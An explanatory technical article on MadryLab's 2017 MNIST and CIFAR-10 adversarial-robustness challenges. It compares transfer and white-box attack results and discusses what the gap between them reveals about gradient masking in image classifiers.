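# Transfer attacks and white-box attacks on Madry's MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges, and what the gap says about gradient masking

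## What were the MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges, and what is gradient masking?

In the summer of 2017, Aleksander Mądry's research group at MIT, MadryLab, invited the public to fool two image classifiers that it had trained to resist deliberate tampering with their inputs. One classifier reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images, and the other sorts the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. For the first few months the group kept the classifiers' weights (the numbers a network learns in training) secret, so entrants had to develop attacks on other networks and try to transfer them. After the group released the weights, attacks that used them directly reduced accuracy considerably more. Interpreting that difference depends on whether the classifiers show gradient masking, a concern with every defence of this kind. A network with gradient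 masking is still easy to fool, but the information that attackers use to choose their changes to an input is obscured.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered image that is close to the original under some measure of distance but that the classifier labels incorrectly. Both challenges measured distance by the largest change to any single pixel and capped that change at epsilon (ε). The cap was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST, and 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 cap is about 0.03 of the range, so the MNIST attacker could change each pixel by nearly ten times as much. An attacker may change every pixel by the full ε at once. A network's robust accuracy against an attack is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under that attack, so a stronger attack gives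 a lower figure.

### How the group trained the networks

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of training as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image with true label y, and S for the set of perturbations δ within the limit. The loss L grows as the network gives less probability to the right label. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the perturbation in S that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible, on average over the data. If the loss stays small for every perturbation in S, no attack within the limit can succeed.

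The difficulty lies in the inner maximum, because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks and no gradient method is sure to find the highest. Attackers approximate it. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

For each pixel the gradient indicates whether brightening or darkening would raise the loss, and FGSM moves the pixel the full distance ε that way. That would be the best possible attack if the loss were a straight slope across the whole allowed region. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, drops this assumption and takes many small steps of size α, with a fresh gradient each time:

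$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Π is the projection, which moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. PGD usually starts at a random point inside the region. An attacker can also run it several times from different starting points (restarts) and count the attack as successful if any run finds an error.

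Adversarial training combines the two problems by running PGD against the current network for each batch of training images, then updating the weights on the perturbed images instead of the originals. Danskin's theorem supports this method. It implies that if the perturbations truly maximize the loss, the ordinary gradient with respect to the weights gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, because the networks' loss is not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues justified the method by observing that the loss on adversarial examples kept falling during training anyway.

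The MNIST network is small, with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters followed by a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. The group trained it against 40 PGD steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10 they used a wide residual network, a deeper design with shortcut connections between layers and ten times the usual width, and trained it against 7 steps of 2. In both cases the steps add up to more than ε but less than twice ε (0.4 against a limit of 0.3 for MNIST, and 14 against 8 for CIFAR-10), so a run can get from the original image to any edge of the region but not from one edge to the opposite one. The group used no restarts in training because each image gets a new random start on every pass through the data.

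Without adversarial training, the networks were highly vulnerable to attack. The same MNIST architecture, trained on clean digits, scored 99.2% on the test set but 6.4% under FGSM. The wide CIFAR-10 network fell from 95.2% to 3.5% under a 20-step PGD attack. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly on MNIST, to 98.8%, but more on CIFAR-10, to 87.3%.

### The rules and the dates

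For the MNIST challenge, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) published the training code, the architecture and two networks, one trained adversarially and one normally. They kept secret the weights and random seed of a third network, which was the target. It was trained by the same procedure as the public adversarially trained network, and only the random initial weights differed. They also posted a SHA-256 hash of the secret network's file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so that entrants could later check that the released network was the one they had attacked.

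Entrants emailed the group a single file containing a perturbed version of the entire test set (10,000 rows of 784 pixel values for MNIST, or 10,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels for CIFAR-10). The group ran a script to confirm that no pixel had changed by more than ε, measured the secret network's accuracy on the file, and sent back that accuracy and the network's prediction for every image. A valid attack that beat all earlier ones went to the top of a public leaderboard. The group's stated aim was to establish how good attacks and defences really were, and it hoped later work on defences would adopt the format.

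The first MNIST entries, the group's own reference points, date from 28 June 2017. The contest was due to last about two months, but the group extended it to 15 October because interest was growing. It released the weights on 19 October and opened a second leaderboard, for attacks on the released network, on 6 November. The CIFAR-10 contest began with reference entries on 12 July. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) first planned to publish the CIFAR-10 weights in September, but released them on 10 December and stopped taking black-box entries the same day. The group accepted attacks on the released MNIST weights until 3 May 2022, when it closed the MNIST challenge to all submissions.

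### White-box, transfer and query-based attacks

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) defines types of attacker by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the training procedure, the architecture, the training data, the randomness used in training and the final weights, and so can run FGSM or PGD on the target itself.

A black-box attacker who lacks the target's weights and the randomness used in its training can still train their own network, called the source network. They build adversarial examples on it with white-box methods and apply them to the target, which is called a transfer attack. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) identifies this as the black-box method that needs no interaction with the target. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) notes that its success depends on how similar the source is to the target.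 The challenges made a similar source easier to train, because they gave entrants the full training procedure except for its random choices.

A query-based attacker, by contrast, sends inputs to the target and uses the outputs to choose the next input. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes such an attacker as having a limited number of queries, and distinguishes score-based attacks, which use the network's probabilities, from decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label. An attacker who sees the probabilities can estimate the target's gradient from how they change when the input changes slightly, or can ignore gradients and keep whichever random changes to the input raise the loss.

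Some attacks combine queries with transfer. Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, sent 800 queries to a digit classifier hosted by Amazon and trained a substitute model on the labels it returned. The Amazon model misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples they made using the substitute.

The 2017 leaderboards tested transfer attacks. Because the group emailed back its predictions, an entrant could in principle have run a decision-based attack with one query per image per email. Such attacks often need up to tens of thousands of closely similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), so this could have taken tens of thousands of emails.

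Mądry and colleagues described transfer attacks as an example of "zero order" attacks, in which the attacker evaluates the target on chosen inputs without gradient feedback. That description fits query-based attacks, but a transfer attack uses another network's gradients at every step and gets no feedback from the target while it runs. A query-based attack measures the target's own loss, so its failure gives some information about that loss, whereas a transfer attack may fail merely because the source network's gradients point in a different direction from the target's.

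### Gradient masking

The term "gradient masking" comes from Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow and colleagues, who used it for defences that produce a model without "useful gradients". A network's gradients are masked when they do not lead an attacker to adversarial examples that exist. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, describe masking geometrically, as a local gradient that does not usefully line up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, counts gradients as masked if they are too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction, whether or not anyone intended this.

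A toy case with a single pixel makes the idea concrete. Let δ be the change to that pixel, with a limit of 0.3 in either direction, and suppose that the classifier errs whenever its loss exceeds 1. Let the loss be

$$L(\delta)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \delta\le 0.1\\ 10\,(\delta-0.1) & \text{if } \delta>0.1\end{cases}$$

The loss is flat around the original image, starts to climb at a change of 0.1, passes 1 at 0.2 and reaches 2 at the limit of 0.3. Every change between 0.2 and 0.3 therefore produces an adversarial example. FGSM finds none of them because the gradient at the original image is zero, so its sign is also zero and the attack returns the image unchanged. PGD started from the same point never moves, however many steps it takes.

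Other searches do better. PGD with a random start lands on the slope one time in three and then climbs to the limit in at most 20 steps of 0.01, so the chance that ten restarts all miss is less than 2%. (With hundreds of pixels, a start on the slope can be far rarer.) A query-based attacker sees no difference between the loss at 0 and at 0.01, but finds the error by trying 0.3. A transfer attacker needs only a source network whose loss rises to the right. FGSM on that network gives δ = 0.3, and the target misclassifies the result. If the source's loss rises to the left, FGSM gives −0.3, where the target is correct, and the transfer attack fails even though the target's gradient is masked. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel, Sinha and colleagues, 2016) describes a case like the successful one, with a defended model that is flat near its training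 points and a substitute that still has a slope.

By comparison, a network with loss 0.6 + δ has a gradient that points toward higher loss everywhere, so FGSM goes straight to the worst allowed change. The loss there is 0.9, and the label is still correct, so this network is robust within the limit without gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) explains the difference in terms of the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Real robustness moves the boundary away from the image, while masking leaves the boundary in place and changes the gradient's direction.

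Masking can come from a design choice. Goodfellow's example is a step that rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels. The image looks the same and the network works as before, but the gradient through the rounding is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a defence's design makes inevitable. They found it in seven of the nine defences they examined from a single 2018 conference, and broke six completely and the seventh partially.

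Training can also produce masking in a network with no such component, and this is the possibility that matters for MadryLab's classifiers. When Mądry and colleagues trained the wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples instead of PGD ones, its accuracy was 95.1% against FGSM and 0.0% against PGD. They attributed this to overfitting to a narrow set of examples. Tramèr and colleagues found a worse problem when they studied single-step training on the much larger ImageNet dataset. This training rewards weights that resist the attack, but it equally rewards weights that bend the loss sharply around each image, so that a single step goes in the wrong direction. One of their networks misclassified 26.6% of images under a single-step attack, and 64.8% when a small random step was added before the gradient step. Its gradients were larger on average than those of an undefended network, so masking does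 not require the flatness seen in the toy example.

A defence that only masks its gradients is not robust, because robustness depends on the inner maximum in the training objective, which is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. Masking lowers the loss that one kind of search finds but not the maximum, so an attacker who searches differently can still find the errors. Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with defensive distillation, which retrains a network on another network's output probabilities and so shrinks its gradients near the training images. FGSM failed when run directly on the distilled MNIST network, but when run on an undistilled substitute it produced examples that fooled the distilled network at every setting they tried. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in a recent CIFAR-10 defence that had 62% robust accuracy under a standard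 suite of attacks, at the same ε of 8 that MadryLab used. Accuracy fell to 11% when they built their examples on a version of the network without the component that masked its gradients, averaged over the defence's randomness and ran the attack for longer.

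## How much weaker were the transfer attacks, and why?

The best transfer attack on the secret MNIST network reduced its accuracy to 92.76%, and the best white-box attack later reduced it to 88.00%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 63.39% and about 44%. These comparisons need some care because white-box attacks kept improving for years after the transfer contests closed, and people put far more effort into the MNIST transfer attacks than into the CIFAR-10 ones.

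### The leaderboards

Ecosyste.ms' *MNIST Adversarial Examples Challenge* reproduces the MNIST transfer leaderboard, which has eight entries. MadryLab supplied four on the opening day as reference points. Florian Tramèr, lead author of the single-step training study described above, submitted two more. The winner was AdvGAN, the method described in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018).

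The entries differ in their source network and in the loss the attack is designed to increase. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends on the probability of the right label. The CW loss, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, compares the network's score for the right label with its highest score for a wrong one.

| Transfer attack on the secret MNIST network | Entrant | Accuracy left | Date (2017) |
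|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | AdvGAN team | 92.76% | 25 September |
| PGD on three adversarially trained copies | Tramèr | 93.54% | 5 July |
| FGSM (CW loss) on "model B", a different architecture | Tramèr | 94.36% | 29 June |
| FGSM (CW loss) on the normally trained public network | MadryLab | 96.08% | 28 June |
| PGD (cross-entropy) on the normally trained public network | MadryLab | 96.81% | 28 June |
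| Gaussian filter on selected pixels, adversarially trained public network | Anonymous | 97.33% | 27 August |
| FGSM (cross-entropy) on the adversarially trained public network | MadryLab | 97.66% | 28 June |
| PGD (cross-entropy) on the adversarially trained public network | MadryLab | 97.79% | 28 June |

Once the weights were public, the group opened the white-box leaderboard with its own attack, 100 steps of PGD with 50 restarts, which reduced accuracy to 89.62%. The often quoted figure of "about 89%" for this network dates from that period. Mądry and colleagues also reported "more than 89%" in their paper, from a similar attack with 20 restarts. Entrants then lowered the accuracy to 88.79% by August 2018, 88.42% by February 2019 and 88.13% by February 2020. The next entry, at 88.06%, is dated 29 February 2019, which is not a valid date. The year was probably 2020, because every other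 new entry improved on the one before it. Siyuan Yi's Guided Local Attack made the last improvement in August 2021, reaching 88.00%. It caused only six more errors in 10,000 images than the 88.06% entry, so these methods were close to the limit of what they could find.

The CIFAR-10 transfer leaderboard has far fewer entries. A copy of the challenge page from August 2018 or later, well after transfer submissions had closed, lists four attacks, all by MadryLab and dated 12 July 2017.

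| Transfer attack on the secret CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD (cross-entropy) on the adversarially trained public network | 63.39% |
| PGD (CW loss) on the adversarially trained public network | 64.38% |
| FGSM (CW loss) on the adversarially trained public network | 67.25% |
| FGSM (CW loss) on the normally trained public network | 85.23% |

Under the rules, any valid attack that beat the leader would take first place, so it seems that no outsider submitted a better one. The lack of a better entry is only weak evidence that one was hard to build. The 63.39% comes from a standard attack on a single source network, and the equivalent entry on MNIST finished last. The figure is therefore safer to read as a baseline than as the best that outsiders could have done.

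The first white-box attack on the released CIFAR-10 weights, in December 2017, reduced the network's accuracy to 47.04%. Tianhang Zheng's Distributionally Adversarial Attack reduced it to 44.71% in August 2018, and AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, later reduced it to 44.04%.

### Counting the errors that each attack adds

Measured in accuracy, the CIFAR-10 gap is four times as wide as the MNIST gap (19.35 percentage points against 4.76). But the CIFAR-10 network makes many more errors under any attack, and it makes more on clean images too. A more useful measure leaves out the errors that the network makes anyway, and asks how many of the errors that a white-box attack adds a transfer attack can also add:

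$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy under transfer}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy under white-box attack}}$$

The released secret networks score 98.53% and 87.14% on clean images, slightly less than the figures in the paper.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98.53% | 87.14% |
| Accuracy under the best transfer attack | 92.76% | 63.39% |
| Accuracy under the best white-box attack | 88.00% | 44.04% |
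| Errors added by transfer, per 10,000 images | 577 | 2,375 |
| Errors added by white-box attack, per 10,000 images | 1,053 | 4,310 |
| Share | 55% | 55% |

On both datasets, the best recorded transfer attack added a little over half as many errors as the best white-box attack. The two fractions are probably similar by coincidence, since the MNIST figure comes from the winner of a three-month contest and the CIFAR-10 figure from an opening-day baseline. With the same transfer attack on both datasets (PGD on the adversarially trained public network, with cross-entropy loss), the errors added are still 55% of the white-box total on CIFAR-10 but only 7% on MNIST.

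The share also depends on the date of the comparison. With the white-box results of late 2017, it would have been 65% on MNIST and 59% on CIFAR-10. Some of today's gap therefore comes from later progress in white-box attacks, which transfer entrants could not match because their contests had closed.

### How AdvGAN works

FGSM and PGD compute a separate perturbation for each image. AdvGAN trains a network, the generator G, to produce perturbations for any image it receives. A second network, the discriminator D, learns to tell perturbed images from originals, and a classifier f supplies the signal about what counts as a successful attack. The generator's training loss has three parts:

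$$L_G = L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{realism}} + \beta\,L_{\text{size}}$$

The first part falls as f makes the errors that the attacker wants. The second falls as the discriminator gets worse at telling x + G(x) from x, which pushes the generator towards natural-looking images. The third is the average of max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c), which penalizes a perturbation only when its overall size exceeds a chosen bound c. The constants α and β set their relative weights. For MNIST, Xiao and colleagues also kept every pixel within 0.3 of its original value. Once trained, the generator can perturb 1,000 images in under a hundredth of a second without further access to f.

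Training the generator requires gradients from f, which an attacker does not have when the network is secret. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained a local stand-in to imitate the target's outputs, and they compared two ways of doing so. In static distillation, the stand-in is trained only on the target's outputs for ordinary images. In dynamic distillation, the attacker alternates between improving the generator against the current stand-in and querying the target on the newly perturbed images to retrain the stand-in. On three undefended MNIST classifiers, the share of images that fooled the target rose from 30.7%, 66.6% and 87.3% with static distillation to 93.4%, 90.1% and 94.0% with dynamic distillation. On two CIFAR-10 classifiers, it rose from 10.3% and 13.3% to 78.5% and 81.8%.

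The winning entry, at 92.76%, may not have relied on transfer alone. Xiao and colleagues could in principle have used the predictions that MadryLab emailed back as labels for dynamic distillation, one round per entry. They do not say whether they did, or how they trained the stand-in model for the contest. If they did use those labels, the entry was partly a query-based attack, and the best result that certainly came from transfer alone is Tramèr's 93.54%, with a share of 47%.

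Xiao and colleagues also report that AdvGAN left the network with 88.93% accuracy in a white-box test, almost four points below the 92.76% from the contest entry. The white-box test used the public network, while the contest entry attacked the secret one, so the gap combines the effect of transfer with any difference between the two networks.

AdvGAN might not have done as well on CIFAR-10. In Xiao and colleagues' black-box tests against classifiers trained on multi-step adversarial examples, it succeeded on 12.2% of MNIST images, compared with 2.4% for FGSM examples transferred from another architecture. On CIFAR-10, AdvGAN succeeded on 24.28% of images and the transferred FGSM examples on 22.96%.

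### Why attacks lose strength in transfer

A transfer attack follows the source network's gradient, so its effect depends on how far that gradient agrees with the target's. For small changes to the image this can be worked out exactly. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss and h the gradient of the source's loss, both at the same image. FGSM on the target moves each pixel in the direction of its own entry in g, and raises the target's loss by ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|. FGSM on the source uses the signs of h instead. The transferred attack achieves this fraction of the white-box increase:

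$$\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{sgn}(h_i)\,g_i}{\sum_i |g_i|} = 2p-1$$

Here p is the fraction of the total Σ|gᵢ| that falls on pixels where the two gradients have the same sign. If the signs agree everywhere, the transferred attack gets the full increase in loss. If p is 75%, it gets half the increase, and at 50% it does no better than chance. The loss is far from linear at an ε of 0.3, so the formula is only a rough guide for MNIST, but it shows why partial agreement can make a transferred attack much weaker.

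*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compared pairs of MNIST classifiers and found that attacks on each produced more similar perturbations when the two classifiers' gradients were more closely aligned. The damage also depends on the target, because a model with small input gradients loses less accuracy to any given perturbation.

To see how training affects gradient alignment, Mądry and colleagues trained the same MNIST architecture twice from different random starts and measured the angle between the two networks' gradients on each test image. After normal training the gradients were somewhat correlated. After training on FGSM examples they were much less so, and the second network classified more of the transferred examples correctly. They also tracked the loss as an image moved towards an adversarial example built on the first network. A normally trained second network's loss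 began to rise soon after the first's, whereas in the more strongly trained pairs it began to rise later and rose less. They did not report the angles for PGD-trained MNIST networks like those in the challenge, so applying the result to the challenge is a plausible extrapolation.

For CIFAR-10, they reported transfer results between many pairs of networks, including PGD-trained ones. In the table below, the source and target networks share an architecture and training method but have different random starts. The attack is seven-step PGD, and the last column uses the same share formula as before.

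| CIFAR-10 networks | Clean accuracy | White-box | Transfer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, normally trained | 92.7% | 1.2% | 6.6% | 94% |
| Wide, normally trained | 95.2% | 4.1% | 0.0% | over 100% |
| Narrow, PGD-trained | 79.4% | 47.1% | 57.7% | 67% |
| Wide, PGD-trained | 87.3% | 50.0% | 64.2% | 62% |

Between normally trained networks, transfer attacks added as many errors as white-box attacks, or nearly as many. Between PGD-trained networks, they added at least a third fewer. Mądry and colleagues concluded that both stronger training and greater capacity reduce transfer. These figures clearly support the conclusion about training, but the evidence for capacity is weaker. The wider network resisted transfer slightly better after PGD training, but it was the more vulnerable of the two after normal training.

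Restarts give a white-box attacker another advantage, independent of alignment, because they can check every run against the target and keep whichever one fools it. A transfer attacker can test candidates only on the source and has to submit one version of each image. In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST tests, going from one 40-step run to twenty 100-step runs lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3% under white-box attack, but only from 96.0% to 95.7% under transfer from an independent copy.

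### The choice of source network

If alignment matters, a source trained in the same way as the target should work best, and on CIFAR-10 it did. The target kept 67.25% accuracy against FGSM with the CW loss when MadryLab ran the attack on the adversarially trained public network, and 85.23%, barely below its clean accuracy, when they ran it on the normally trained one. On MNIST the normally trained source worked better. Accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy was 96.81% with that source and 97.79% with the adversarially trained one.

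Later studies of photographs agree with the CIFAR-10 result. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine attacks across 181 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, using MadryLab's ε for CIFAR-10. Attacks worked better when the source and target were both defended or both undefended. Against defended CIFAR-10 targets, even the least effective defended source lowered accuracy by 4.61 points more on average than undefended sources did. Fenaux and colleagues calculate that testing with only undefended sources can understate the damage by a factor of up to 3.73.

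Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found a larger effect on ImageNet. Adversarially trained targets kept 48.09% accuracy against adversarial examples made on normally trained models, but 13.16% against those made on adversarially trained models. They suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features, and so to share weaknesses. But their ε was 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, twice the limit in MadryLab's CIFAR-10 challenge, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that tests with a limit this large can overstate how well attacks transfer.

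The MNIST reversal seems to reflect a weakness of one source network more than a general rule about digits. It rests on a difference of 98 images out of 10,000. Tramèr also used adversarially trained sources, and PGD on three of them reduced accuracy to 93.54%, well below anything MadryLab got from the normally trained network. The likely reason is that a perturbation that raises the loss on three separately trained networks depends less on the quirks of any one of them, though the leaderboard entry gives no analysis. Fenaux and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Na and colleagues, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, in which a multi-step attack transferred better between adversarially trained networks.

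There are two possible explanations for why the public network was such a poor source, though no experiment in either paper separates them. The first is that PGD was already weak on the public network. In Xiao and colleagues' white-box tests on that network, PGD left accuracy at 93.66% and AdvGAN left it at 88.93%, so PGD was missing many adversarial examples even before transfer. If the source's gradients are a poor guide, examples built from them will be weak on every target. The second is that both MNIST networks learned thresholding filters in their first layers, which may also contribute because a change that crosses one network's threshold need not cross the other's.

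Better algorithms can make up for some of the disadvantage of a mismatched source. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) trained a generator against a classifier that kept learning to resist it, so that the generator's perturbations would work on a whole class of networks. The paper tested this attack on the challenges' adversarially trained public networks, using sources without adversarial training. The attack left accuracy at 94.1% on MNIST and 78.4% on CIFAR-10, while the older transfer attacks in the same test left at least 96.9% and 82.8%. The CIFAR-10 result is clearly better than the 85.23% that FGSM achieved from a normally trained source. Accuracy was still 15 points higher than ordinary PGD left it in 2017 using an adversarially trained source, although the exact targets differ. On CIFAR-10, then, a well-matched source helped more than three years of improvements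 in transfer algorithms.

The same holds for more recent defences. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested ten transfer attacks from normally trained source models on three adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, with ε = 4/255. Each attack succeeded on fewer than 3% of images, while AutoAttack succeeded on 43% to 51%. Switching to robust source models raised success rates by an average of 6.42 percentage points against robust targets, but lowered them by about 35 points against an undefended target. Against one of the strongest defended networks, the switch raised the GHOST transfer attack's success rate from 0.53% to 8.16%, about a third of AutoAttack's 26%.

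A low success rate from one source can therefore reflect the source more than the target. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reached this conclusion from 3,540 source-target pairs among 60 detectors. Some sources revealed weaknesses that others missed, and averaging over mixed sources could also hide those weaknesses. MadryLab's MNIST challenge had provided an earlier example within a week of opening, when using three adversarially trained sources instead of one raised the secret network's error rate from 2.21% to 6.46%.

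## What can weak transfer attacks tell us about gradient masking?

If a transfer attack does more damage than a white-box attack, the target network is probably masking its gradients. On both of MadryLab's networks, the best white-box attack did more damage than the best transfer attack. That result is not reliable evidence that a network isn't masking its gradients, and several published defences show why.

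### The logic of the comparison

A white-box attacker can do everything a transfer attacker can, including training a source network and carrying its adversarial examples over. The best possible white-box attack is therefore at least as strong as any transfer attack. Real attacks fall short of the best possible one, so each measured accuracy is only an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy under the worst allowed change to every image. If R is the true robust accuracy, W the accuracy under a white-box attack and T the accuracy under a transfer attack, then

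$$R \le \min(W,\,T)$$

When T is lower than W, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples for at least W − T of the images. Masking is a likely cause because the attack had access to the network's own gradients, although too few steps could also explain the misses. When T is higher than W, R could be anywhere from zero to W, and the transfer result doesn't narrow that range.

A white-box attack can also miss adversarial examples that a transfer attack finds, even if it fools the network on more images overall, and the totals don't show these misses. Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and scoring each image by the attack that works best on it.

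They list five behaviours that suggest masking, and the transfer comparison is a case of the second:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. This suggests that the iterative attack is getting stuck at a local peak of the loss.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the size of the change still fail on some images. Without a limit, an attacker could turn every image the same shade of grey, so failure means that the attack is searching badly.
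- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points inside the allowed region, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Raising ε does not raise the attack's success rate.

Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not cover every case of masking.

### Cases that the comparison caught

The comparison works well for the wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained only on FGSM examples. They attacked it directly and with FGSM examples from other networks.

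| Attack on the FGSM-trained network | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 90.3% |
| White-box FGSM | 95.1% |
| FGSM from a second FGSM-trained network | 92.2% |
| FGSM from a PGD-trained network | 72.8% |
| FGSM from a normally trained network | 53.7% |
| White-box PGD, 7 steps | 0.0% |

The network was more accurate under white-box FGSM than on clean images, but the same attack transferred from a normally trained network reduced its accuracy to 53.7%. White-box FGSM therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 41.4% of the images. PGD found one for every image, while the transferred attack succeeded on fewer than half. The wide PGD-trained network was less accurate under white-box FGSM (56.1%) than under the best of six transferred FGSM attacks (67.0%), as expected of a network with useful gradients.

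How clearly the transfer attack revealed gradient masking depended on the source network. If the second FGSM-trained network had been the only source, the gap would have been 2.9 points, small enough to overlook. FGSM training had made FGSM ineffective on both networks, so the examples built on either one were weak. Tramèr and colleagues found the same effect on ImageNet. An undefended network misclassified 39.2% of single-step examples built on another undefended network, but only 31.1% of those built on a network with single-step adversarial training.

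The same could happen with MadryLab's adversarially trained public networks. They share a training procedure with the secret networks, and if that procedure caused masking in both, attacks would transfer weakly between them.

The comparison also revealed masking in thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros (with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000). The encoding jumps from one pattern to the next, so it has no useful gradient. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own white-box attack. Examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered accuracy further, to 67%, which Athalye and colleagues took as a sign of masking. They then used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute gradients for a new attack, and accuracy fell to 30%.

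### Networks that resist transfer but not white-box attacks

A network can resist transfer attacks and still have almost no white-box robustness. Tramèr and colleagues trained such networks with ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the adversarial examples from other networks with fixed weights. The network in training cannot lower its loss on these examples by weakening the attack, as it can in ordinary single-step training.

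One ImageNet classifier trained with ensemble adversarial training scored 75.8% on clean images and 66.6% under the strongest transfer attack in the original tests. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) report in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that white-box attacks reduced the accuracy of ensemble adversarial training to 1.3%. They also lowered the 66.6% to 47.1% with a transfer attack from a source model they had trained on multi-step adversarial examples.

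PubDef, a later defence, shows a wider gap. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed it for attackers who can use public networks but cannot train their own or send many queries. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on PGD examples from four public networks, then tested it with 264 transfer attacks (11 algorithms on each of 24 source networks).

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Strongest of the transfer attacks | Query-based attack, 1,000 queries |
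|---|---|---|---|
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 8.8% |
| Best public adversarially trained network of the same design | 85.3% | 68.8% | 67.3% |

PubDef is the more robust network by almost 20 points under transfer attacks. But white-box PGD with enough steps reduced its accuracy to 0%, and a query-based attack that uses no gradients reduced it almost as far. Sitawarin and colleagues expected the white-box result and recommend PubDef only where the weights can be kept secret.

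In both cases, white-box attacks used the gradients to find adversarial examples, so the gradients were not masked. These networks show that transfer attacks can fail even when nearly every image has an adversarial example, so weak transfer is poor evidence that a network has few adversarial examples.

### Masking that the comparison missed

The more direct objection is that some networks had misleading gradients even though the white-box attack beat the black-box one. Kannan and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier to give similar scores to an image and its adversarial version, a method they called adversarial logit pairing. Its accuracy was 27.9% under white-box attacks of up to 10 steps and 46.7% under transfer attacks, which is the order expected of a network with useful gradients.

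In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on a released version of the classifier and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. They plotted the loss around test images and found it was sometimes bumpier than an undefended network's and lower close to the image. PGD needed more steps to get through this region, but the network was no more robust than an undefended one. Kannan and colleagues told them that the published figures came from different, unreleased networks, which weakens the comparison between the published 46.7% and the 0.6%.

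Gomes provides cases without that problem, although the black-box attack, SPSA, was query-based. SPSA estimates the gradient from how the loss changes at random nearby points. All four accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 at an ε of 8.

| Defence | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
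| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |

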